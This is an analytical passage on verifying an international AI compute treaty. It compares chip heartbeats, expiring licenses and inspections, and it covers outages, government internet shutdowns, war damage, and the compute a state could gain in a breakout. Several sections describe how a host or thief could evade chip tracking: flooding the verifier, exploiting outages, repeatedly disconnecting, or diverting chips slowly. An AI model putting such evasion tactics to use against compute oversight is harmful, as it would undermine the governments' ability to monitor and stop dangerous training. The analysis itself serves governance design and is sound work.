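War damage lasts much longer. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. On April 30 it said that its Emirates region still could not reliably support customers' applications. No grace period measured in days would cover an outage that long, and chips might really disappear from a data center damaged in a war.

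The verifier's own suppliers can also fail. Cloudflare's review of the last quarter of 2025 mentions incidents at several of the largest cloud platforms and at Cloudflare itself. In another outage, in February 2026, Cloudflare withdrew some customers' routes to the internet. A verifier that rented all its servers from one cloud company, or put them all behind one protection service, could lose contact with every chip if that supplier made a mistake.

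Petrie's 2025 paper on hardware off-switches recommends using licenses that last several days and preparing another route for renewals, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

A satellite link could probably carry the traffic. For 100,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each, a renewal would send 100 million 16-byte nonces (1.6 gigabytes) and receive as many 64-byte signatures (6.4 gigabytes). This would take about 30 minutes on a link that sends 10 megabits per second and receives 100. The firmware design needs far less data because each chip uses one small file. Petrie suggests that owners could request licenses for unconnected chips by email. But the satellite equipment has to be in place before the outage, and the issuer has to be able to receive requests that way.

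These answers suit accidental outages but work less well when the host government has cut the cable, because it can also seize the satellite dish and turn the courier back at the border.

### When the host government cuts the connection

Governments often cut off the internet. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, a report by the digital rights group Access Now, counts a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024. The Wire (2026) reports that 75 of them continued into 2026. The total seems to include long-running blocks on particular communication platforms, which would not stop a heartbeat, so it overstates how often a data center would lose contact.

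Many complete internet shutdowns are short and have nothing to do with chips. Ohlsen counts ten in Sudan in April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours, and three in Iraq in June, each lasting about 90 minutes. Both governments imposed them to prevent cheating in national exams. A verifier that opened an investigation after an hour's silence from chips in these countries would have opened one during every shutdown.

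Iran's shutdowns were much longer. According to Cloudflare (2026), the first began on January 8, and traffic returned briefly twice before starting to recover on January 27. The second began on February 28, as military strikes on the country escalated, and lasted 88 days. Heartbeats from any governed chips in Iran would have stopped for almost three months. If the chips had needed weekly licenses from abroad, nearly all the chips would have stopped working by mid-March.

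A government that shuts down the public internet can usually keep chosen connections open. Cloudflare found that Iran used "whitelists" and "white SIM cards" to give selected users access to approved sites, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An agreement could therefore require the host to keep the verifier's connection working during any shutdown it orders. If the host kept its own ministries online while the data center's link stayed down, it would struggle to explain the lost signal as a side effect of the shutdown.

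With heartbeats, a government loses little by cutting the link, since the chips keep working. If the chips need licenses, a government that cuts the link to hide a theft loses the use of its chips when the licenses expire. That is an advantage in an agreement between rival states, if the licenses can withstand a state's attacks. But foreign companies and hospitals in the same country would also lose their computing because of a decision they had no part in.

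These causes can also coincide. The Iranian shutdown began the day Israel and the United States launched their strikes. Within 72 hours, security researchers had recorded 149 hacktivist claims of flooding attacks on 110 organizations in 16 countries, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year. By March 3, drones had damaged the AWS sites. A verifier with chips across the region might have had to deal with flooding attacks, a government network shutdown and damaged buildings in the same week. A backup plan that assumes only one thing will go wrong at a time would have failed that week, when the chance of a seizure was also unusually high.

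### When nobody can issue a license

The issuer may refuse to renew a license. Al Ramiah and colleagues want this option for emergencies, and a rival could use it to apply pressure. The issuer may also fail to renew because it loses its signing key, is bombed or makes a mistake. Heartbeats don't have this problem, because the chips keep running if the verifier stops working.

Petrie recommends backup keys and joint signing, which protect against accidents and against a single signatory refusing to sign. If any six of nine signatories can sign a license, three can be offline or have lost their keys without stopping anyone's chips.

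Baker and colleagues mention a design in which the verifier could not refuse licenses. The host would keep a small number of chips that could approve license requests, and the verifier would know which chips these were and monitor all communication with them. A broken cable abroad would not stop anyone's work, because the approving chips would be in the host's own country. Chips that were stolen and taken elsewhere would still need a license. However, a host breaking the agreement could keep approving its own licenses, so the verifier would again have evidence but no way to shut the chips down.

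#### Germany's missing websites

On May 5, 2026, many German websites became unreachable because DENIC, the registry for .de internet addresses, mistakenly published invalid signatures during a routine change of keys (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*). Servers that look up addresses for users had to reject any .de address with a bad signature. The failure lasted almost four hours, but Cloudflare ended it about an hour early for users of its lookup service by switching off the signature check for .de.

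Neuteboom and colleagues argue that this override was justified because the fault was widespread, publicly confirmed and affected every checking server equally. Chip owners could not do the same, because a switch that let honest owners bypass a faulty issuer would also let thieves bypass a working one. Instead, the designers would have to prepare a second issuer in advance, with keys that the chips already accept. It could stay inactive until several governments publicly confirmed that the main issuer had failed, and then sign only short-term licenses.

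Recovering from an outage would also require spare capacity. During the .de outage, users' software retried failed lookups, often three or more times, which added to the load. In Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the issuer normally signs about 23,000 licenses per second. If every block needed a new license after an outage, issuing them at that rate would take 12 hours, even without retries.

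#### The headsets that could not update

Some issuers forget to renew their certificates. On March 7, 2018, a security certificate for the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset's software expired, and Rifts everywhere stopped working. According to Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018), Oculus could not send the fix through its usual software updates because the expired certificate blocked those too. Neowin reported that users could get around the problem by setting their computers' clocks back.

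The same thing happened to Logitech's Mac software in January 2026. Cult of Mac reported that an expired certificate stopped the apps and their built-in updater, so users had to download a patch themselves. Logitech (2026) confirmed that the expired certificate also affected the offline installer that organizations use to set up many computers.

As the Oculus case shows, the repair must not depend on the permission that has expired. A chip without a valid license should still be able to load a new one, install signed firmware and run basic diagnostics. Petrie's firmware design lets a halted chip accept new licenses. But if the fault were in the license check, the owner would need a firmware update, and the chip would have to install it without a valid license.

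### Keeping a hospital's computing running

Scher and Thiergart point out that unplugging a whole data center would harm people who rely on its other computing, so they recommend keeping important non-AI computing in separate buildings. Separate buildings would not help a hospital that uses the AI chips themselves, for instance to analyze scans.

One compromise is RAND's proposal, described by Ansari, to slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expires. But a scan that normally takes 10 seconds would then take almost 17 minutes. The parties might do better to reserve some chips for essential services and give them longer licenses. Reserving 1% of the chips in a building with 100,000 would set aside 1,000, which could have run at full speed throughout Iran's 88-day shutdown if they had 90-day licenses and uninterrupted power.

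A host that misused the reserve would have 1,000 chips for up to three months, so the reserve should be no larger than the essential services need. Inspectors could also check the reserve chips more often than the others. A government would have a reason to exaggerate how many chips its hospitals use, so the parties would have to agree on the number before a crisis.

### How mass silence hides a removal

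Suppose someone floods the verifier's servers with traffic for 50 hours, and thieves take 5,000 chips from a fleet of a million on the first night. Such a sudden loss would normally be obvious, but during the flood all million chips are silent, so the theft doesn't change the number missing. When the flood ends, 995,000 chips report again and the 5,000 do not, so the thieves have gained about two days before the loss shows.

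A long power cut hides theft better, because some chips that weren't stolen won't restart afterwards. If 10,000 of those needed repairs, the 5,000 stolen chips would be a third of the chips still offline, and investigators would have to work through the rest to find them. Internet traffic data alone would not show which outages were suspicious. Ohlsen notes that Tanzania's power cut in June 2026 looked almost the same in Cloudflare's data as the internet blackout its government imposed during the October 2025 election.

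A host could also remove chips during an outage and return them before the connection was restored. Every chip would then reply, so none would be listed as silent. After a long outage, the verifier should therefore ask for a fresh reply, each chip's usage counter, and the records that neighboring servers kept of each other.

The verifier can look for a theft during the outage because it needs only a small sample. Looking for 5,000 missing chips at a site with 100,000 takes 59 random checks, and even a very slow satellite connection could carry the signed replies. Looking for the same loss across a fleet of a million takes 598 checks. A thief who flooded the main servers but couldn't block the satellite connection would gain much less time.

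### When to extend a grace period

The internet's address system already has a rule for using expired information. *RFC 8767*, by Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, lets a lookup server keep using an expired address only if it has tried and failed to get a fresh one. They suggest a limit of one to three days. In their experience, less than a day is enough for the vast majority of outages, while up to a week gives people time to notice a problem and fix it. This rule kept many German websites reachable in May 2026.

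Lawrence and colleagues warn that an attacker could flood the source of the addresses to keep old ones in use for longer. They are not very worried, because anyone able to do that could probably do much worse. But a thief wants a stolen chip to keep running on an old permission, so the rule needs stricter conditions for chips.

#### Why a fixed extension fails

Suppose the verifier normally allows three days of silence and adds 10 days whenever a site loses its network. A government that controls the network can get the extra time by unplugging a cable. It can reconnect the site for an hour, let every chip respond, and unplug the cable again. If it did this 28 times a year, the site would be in contact for only 28 hours without missing a deadline. In each gap, the government would have 13 days to take chips elsewhere, use them and bring them back.

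The verifier needs evidence about the chips as well as the outage, because proof that the outage is real doesn't show that the chips are still in place. The extended deadline should depend on when someone last had good reason to believe they were, rather than on how long the network has been down.

The verifier can extend a heartbeat's grace period without reaching the chip, because the period exists only in the verifier's records, but a license extension has to reach the chip as a new license. If the designer instead built the chip to run for another 10 days whenever it couldn't connect, a thief could trigger the extension by disconnecting the chip.

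#### A policy with an end

The following rules show how an agreement could combine the different kinds of evidence. The numbers are only examples, starting from an ordinary grace period of three days.

| Evidence | What the verifier learns | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or host explains the silence | Nothing it can check | No change |
| Independent measurements confirm a wide outage | The connection is down | Five days after the last valid reply |
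| A sealed local log arrives by satellite or courier | The servers stayed near one another until the last entry | Three days after the last entry, but at most 14 days after the last valid reply or visit |
| Inspectors check a random sample in person | Few, if any, chips are missing | Seven days after the visit |

The log has a 14-day limit because machines that are moved together can keep confirming each other's presence. It should also come from sealed, tamper-resistant equipment so that the owner can't write false entries. If the host government ordered the outage, the verifier should accept only a visit as evidence, since the host could have left the connection open.

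Any extension should end as soon as the connection returns or the owner refuses a visit. Once the connection returns, the owner would have one day to get every chip to respond and to hand over the logs and usage counters, and would have to produce any chip that had broken down. To stop a host from stringing together many short outages, the verifier could inspect any site that had been silent for more than 10 days in total over a year, whatever the reasons.

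If the verifier's servers are under attack or the license issuer has failed, the owners are not to blame. The verifier could then extend every deadline by the length of the failure, provided the fault is public, confirmed and the same for everyone, which are the conditions Neuteboom and colleagues gave for their override. It would still need to check a random sample of chips by another route, because thieves might have caused the failure.

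If the chips used expiring licenses, the courier or inspector who brought the evidence out could also take new licenses in, each with only enough allowance to last until the new deadline. The chips would need to hold at least three days' allowance at all times, or they would stop before anyone arrived.

Under these rules, neither the 20-hour outage in Saint Lucia nor the 49.7-hour flood would have required an extension. An 88-day government shutdown of the network would require 13 visits, the first by the third day and the rest a week apart. If the host refused a visit, the grace period would end, and chips that use expiring licenses would stop within days.

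In a war, inspectors may be unable to reach a site even if its owner wants them to. With heartbeats, the verifier could only list the chips as unaccounted for and try again later. With licenses, it would have to either let the chips stop or renew their licenses without knowing who held the chips. At the damaged AWS sites in the Emirates, letting the chips stop would have done little harm, since customers already couldn't rely on them. At an undamaged building that served hospitals, the verifier could renew licenses only for the reserved chips and accept the risk that someone else was using them.

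## How much computing a breakout gains before it is stopped

An alarm does little good in a breakout if the violator finishes the forbidden work before anyone acts on it. The choice between heartbeats, licenses and inspections therefore depends partly on how much computing a violator can do before the chips stop, and whether that is enough to complete the work.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a government seizes the imagined building with its 100,000 chips, cuts the network link and starts a forbidden training run. The chips sent daily heartbeats until then, and the grace period is three days. Before the run stops, the verifier has to raise the alarm and find out what happened, governments have to agree on a response, and someone has to carry it out.

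The check-in interval and the grace period overlap because the verifier counts the grace period from the last valid reply. It therefore raises the alarm between two and three days after the link goes dead. With hourly heartbeats, the alarm would come sooner only if the verifier also shortened the grace period.

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of the later stages. A country with a concern notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision or for stopping the chips, so the table's figures for those two stages are invented.

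| Stage | Time in this example | Chip feature that could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | 3 days | More frequent heartbeats |
| Host's explanation | 5 days | Attestations and usage counters, if the host supplies them |
| Council's decision to inspect | 7 days (invented) | None |
| Access for inspectors | 1 day | None |
| Agreeing on a response and stopping the chips | 30 days (invented) | A license that expires |

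The total delay is 46 days. If the verifier relied on monthly visits instead of heartbeats, it could be as long as 73 days. Heartbeats would save up to 27 days, but cutting the grace period from three days to an hour would save only three more. Most of the remaining delay is the time governments take to decide, which better heartbeats wouldn't shorten.

The last stage could also take much longer than 30 days. Under the draft, except in emergencies, countries are expected to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans before they sabotage or attack a data center. Scher and colleagues mention two arrangements that might shorten this stage if a country withdrew from the agreement, though their draft requires neither. Each side could install kill switches in the other's clusters, although a switch that waited for a command would not work once the host had cut the link. Alternatively, the parties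 could put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them.

Delays add up with heartbeats, but an expiring license runs down while the governments are still talking. Licensed chips stop when someone stops them or when their licenses run out, whichever comes first. Nobody has to agree to stop the chips, as long as the license issuer doesn't agree to renew.

### From days to FLOP

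The computing that a violator gains is a simple product:

computing gained = number of chips × speed × utilization × delay

Speed here means a chip's peak rate in FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful work, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would perform in one day:

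100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the building would pass that limit in about seven hours. In a week it would perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times the limit.

The largest training runs use much more computing. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP. The building would need about 145 days to match Grok 4 and more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

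The next table repeats the calculation for smaller stocks and for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip from the Blackwell generation that performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the same precision.

| Chips | FLOP in a week | Time to 10^24 | Time to 5 × 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7 hours | 145 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.9 days | 4 years | 8 years |
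| 5,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5.8 days | 8 years | 16 years |
| 100,000 B200s | 5.4 × 10^25 | 3 hours | 64 days | 129 days |

All these times could be about half as long if the run used 8-bit numbers throughout. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit format, almost twice the 16-bit rate. The MIRI draft would count every 8-bit operation toward its limit.

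Whether a weekly check is frequent enough therefore depends on the rule it enforces. A training run the size of Grok 4, started from scratch on 100,000 H100s, would be only 5% complete after a week, leaving the verifier more than four months to respond. Even the 46-day delay would give the violator only about a third of the necessary computing. But the same building could perform five times the draft's computing limit in the 36 hours its government has to acknowledge a message.

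A training run can pass a low limit without being dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit conservatively because nobody knows how large a run has to be to become dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as their limit. If runs became dangerous only at 10^26, the building would need another 29 days to reach that level after passing 10^24. A low limit can therefore give governments time to respond, but only if the verifier finds out soon after someone crosses it.

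#### Why the margin shrinks

A violator can save a partly trained model, stop, and continue months later, so 21 separate weeks of hidden computing on 100,000 H100s would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4. The verifier should therefore add up all the unexplained time at a site instead of judging each silence separately.

Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, work that takes 145 days now would take 48 days a year from now and 16 days the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction on its own, according to the same research. A similar jump would cut the 145 days to 20, and the verifier might have no warning.

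Epoch AI finds, however, that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. While that growth continued, a violator who wanted to match the newest model would need more computing each year. But an agreement that stopped others from training larger models would also stop that increase. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

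### Forbidden work that takes less time

Post-training, the further training of an existing model, can change what the model does with a small fraction of the computing used to train it originally. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could try to prevent large modifications. The building with 100,000 H100s would reach the post-training limit in 42 minutes, and 5,000 stolen H100s would reach it in 14 hours, so a three-day grace period is too long in either case.

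Running many copies of a finished model takes even less time to get going, because the violator has no training run to complete. A rough calculation shows the scale. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, that it produces. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips manage only 10% utilization, since they are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. Then 5,000 H100s could produce:

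5,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 2.5 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, 50,000 copies could run at once on a total of 2.5 million tokens per second. In a week, they would do as much work as one copy could do in about 960 years.

How dangerous that would be depends on the model. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They expected monitoring to become harder as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and Thiergart thought future agreements might have to focus on post-training or on running models, and suggested strong security to keep a model's weights (its learned parameters) inside a closely monitored data center.

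If the model's weights leaked, tracking the chips might no longer be enough. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that people could copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards, which no one proposes to fit with heartbeats.

### Three breakouts

The table compares a theft, a seizure and a slow diversion. It assumes one-week licenses, monthly inspections, and daily heartbeats with a three-day grace period.

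| | 5,000 chips carried away | A site with 100,000 chips seized, power on | 10 chips a day taken from a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Alarm within 3 days | Alarm within 3 days, but only if the host cuts the link | Each chip looks like a breakdown |
| Expiring license | Chips stop at once, or after 20 days if they hold three spare licenses | Chips stop within 7 days, or 27 with three spares | Each chip stops at once, or after 20 days with three spares |
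| On-site check | 95% chance of finding a gap at the next visit | Host refuses entry or expels resident inspectors | 95% chance each month that the owner can't produce a chip |
| Does the computing stop by itself? | Only with licenses | Only with licenses, and only if renewals stop | Only with licenses |

#### Chips carried away

Stolen chips do no computing while they are being moved. To use all 5,000, the thieves need a building with about 6.5 megawatts of power, cooling and a fast internal network. Unless they have already prepared one, the heartbeat alarm will come before the forbidden work starts. But the alarm doesn't stop the chips, and if nobody finds them, the delay in the formula equals the rest of the chips' working lives.

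In export control, the usual problem is that diverted chips keep running after the alarm. Over five years, 5,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the computing used to train Grok 4. Raising the alarm after three days instead of ten makes little difference to that total, but it gives investigators a better chance of reaching the reseller before the company disappears.

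With Petrie's hardware licenses, the thieves gain no computing, because the chips lose their allowance when someone unplugs them. With the firmware version, three spare licenses per chip would let the 5,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's limit for new models. The spares would stay valid while the thieves prepared their building. Even one spare per chip would be enough to exceed the limit, since it lasts 6.8 days and the chips would reach the limit in 5.8.

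#### A site seized with the power on

Here the violating state already has the power, cooling and network it needs, so the run can start within the hour. By the time the grace period ends, the 100,000 chips could have performed 10^25 FLOP. If the chips need licenses and the state has no spare ones, they would stop within a week, after performing at most 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Three spare licenses per chip would raise the total to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a fifth of the computing in a training run the size of Grok 4's. The license figures assume that the state can't break the licensing mechanism, which is doubtful if the mechanism is implemented in firmware.

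The seized building would stay below 10^24 FLOP only if no chip ever held more than seven hours' allowance, far less than the several days Petrie recommends for the sake of honest owners. Licenses can therefore limit a frontier-scale run at a site this large, but they can't enforce the draft's limit.

Losing contact with chips reveals only a host that has moved or disconnected them. A careful host might leave its chips connected at their registered location, so the heartbeats and licenses would continue. The verifier would then need something like Cankaya's network taps to check what the chips were computing.

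#### Ten chips a day

A slow diversion starts with very little computing, but the stock grows every day. If the thief puts each chip to work immediately, the total after *d* days is about 10 × d² ÷ 2 chip-days. One H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so reaching 10^24 takes roughly 29,000 chip-days:

10 × d² ÷ 2 ≈ 29,000, so d ≈ 76

By then the thief has 760 chips. The heartbeat system will have recorded each one as silent, but 10 stolen chips a day don't stand out among about 247 ordinary breakdowns.

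Inspectors do much better if they ask to see a random sample of the broken chips. Two monthly inspections would take place before day 76, and each would have a 95% chance of exposing the thief, so the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. The inspectors would still have to find the missing chips, but there would be at most about 600 of them at that point.

Firmware licenses with three spares would slow the thief down. Each chip would run for 20 days and then stop, so only about 200 diverted chips could be working at any time. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five months instead of 11 weeks. With hardware licenses, the diverted chips would not run at all.

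### What nuclear inspectors count as timely

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has long had to decide how quickly it should be able to detect that a state has diverted nuclear material. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). It then estimates the conversion time, the time the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the conversion times in the table below, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the agency's detection targets at the time. Longer targets could apply in a state where the agency had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

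| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection target in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds of these that have not been in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume a state that already has the factories, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the bomb. Cochran checked the shortest estimate against history and calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

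Cochran objects that a one-month target is too slow, because a state could finish the parts in 10 days. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must report to its board, the board must report to the UN Security Council, and governments must then put pressure on the state. Actual inspections were also less frequent than the targets implied, because the agency was short of resources and member states resisted. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a broad range of views on how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion and whether they should put more effort into detecting smaller diversions instead.

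A declared enrichment plant presents much the same problem as a seized data center. Cochran quotes the nuclear expert Marvin Miller, who warned that a state could take over a plant that makes reactor fuel and reconfigure it to produce weapons-grade uranium. A centrifuge plant typically returns to full production within hours of such a change.

The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. It checks frequently during the year to detect abrupt diversion and balances the accounts over a longer period to detect protracted diversion. A chip verifier could likewise use heartbeats to detect sudden losses and regular inspections of broken chips to detect slow ones.

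### A conversion time for chips

For AI, the natural equivalent of a significant quantity is a limit in FLOP. The conversion time is then how long a well-prepared violator needs to reach it, with the data, the code and the power ready:

conversion time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilization)

A chip's conversion time depends on how many other chips it can work with, whereas uranium metal takes about as long to machine in one country as in another. Reaching the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take seven hours with 100,000 H100s, about three days with 10,000 and 29 days with 1,000. With a three-day grace period, the largest site would reach the limit before the period ended, but the smallest would still need almost four more weeks, leaving time for a response.

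A verifier can't set each building's deadline separately, though, because several modest sites could share one large run. If one government controls 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, it is safest to treat them as a single stock of 100,000 chips, even if the slower links between sites would reduce utilization somewhat.

Cochran's objection applies here too, because the conversion time has to be long enough for both the alarm and the response. When it is only seven hours, no treaty body can respond in time, so the parties would have to reduce something else in the formula. The MIRI draft would allow limits on how fast chips can compute or exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe one version in which groups of 128 chips have fast internal connections but very slow external ones. The slow links could carry a model's text output but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during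 training. A host that seized the building could try to rewire the chips, but rewiring 100,000 of them would take time.

After a license expired, RAND's proposal to slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed would stretch the seven hours to 29 days. The most drastic option is to have no AI chips at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry, but they do not think the extra time is clearly worth giving up the chips' other uses.

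#### How fast the proposals expect to be

Shavit's system is designed to catch a forbidden training run within a fixed time after it ends (30 days in the worked examples). At random moments, about once every 10 days, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for the fingerprints they find.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full utilization. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, a randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having been used in the run. A chip that was used has a 95% chance of having saved a fingerprint in any 30-day period. Each check of a random chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run, and about 60 checks over the year give a 90% chance of catching it. For a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still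 above the MIRI draft's limit, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. To catch a run before it finishes, a verifier could aim for a fraction of the limit and spread its checks over time. Aiming for a quarter of the limit would require roughly four times as many checks. Shavit also assumes that a violator will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The system could deter such a violator even if the proof came a month late, but it would not stop a government that had openly seized a building.

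Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. Running 5,000 H100s for three months would provide about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier that took a week or two to notice such a run would still have time to act. The same chips could finish a run at the MIRI draft's limit in under six days, but that case is outside the scope Baker and colleagues consider.

Scher and colleagues want the fastest response. They modeled their procedure for disputes on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification. They cut this to five days and suggested that even five might be too long. They hope that, with a shorter deadline, a country that suspects a breakout will wait for a ruling before attacking the data center.
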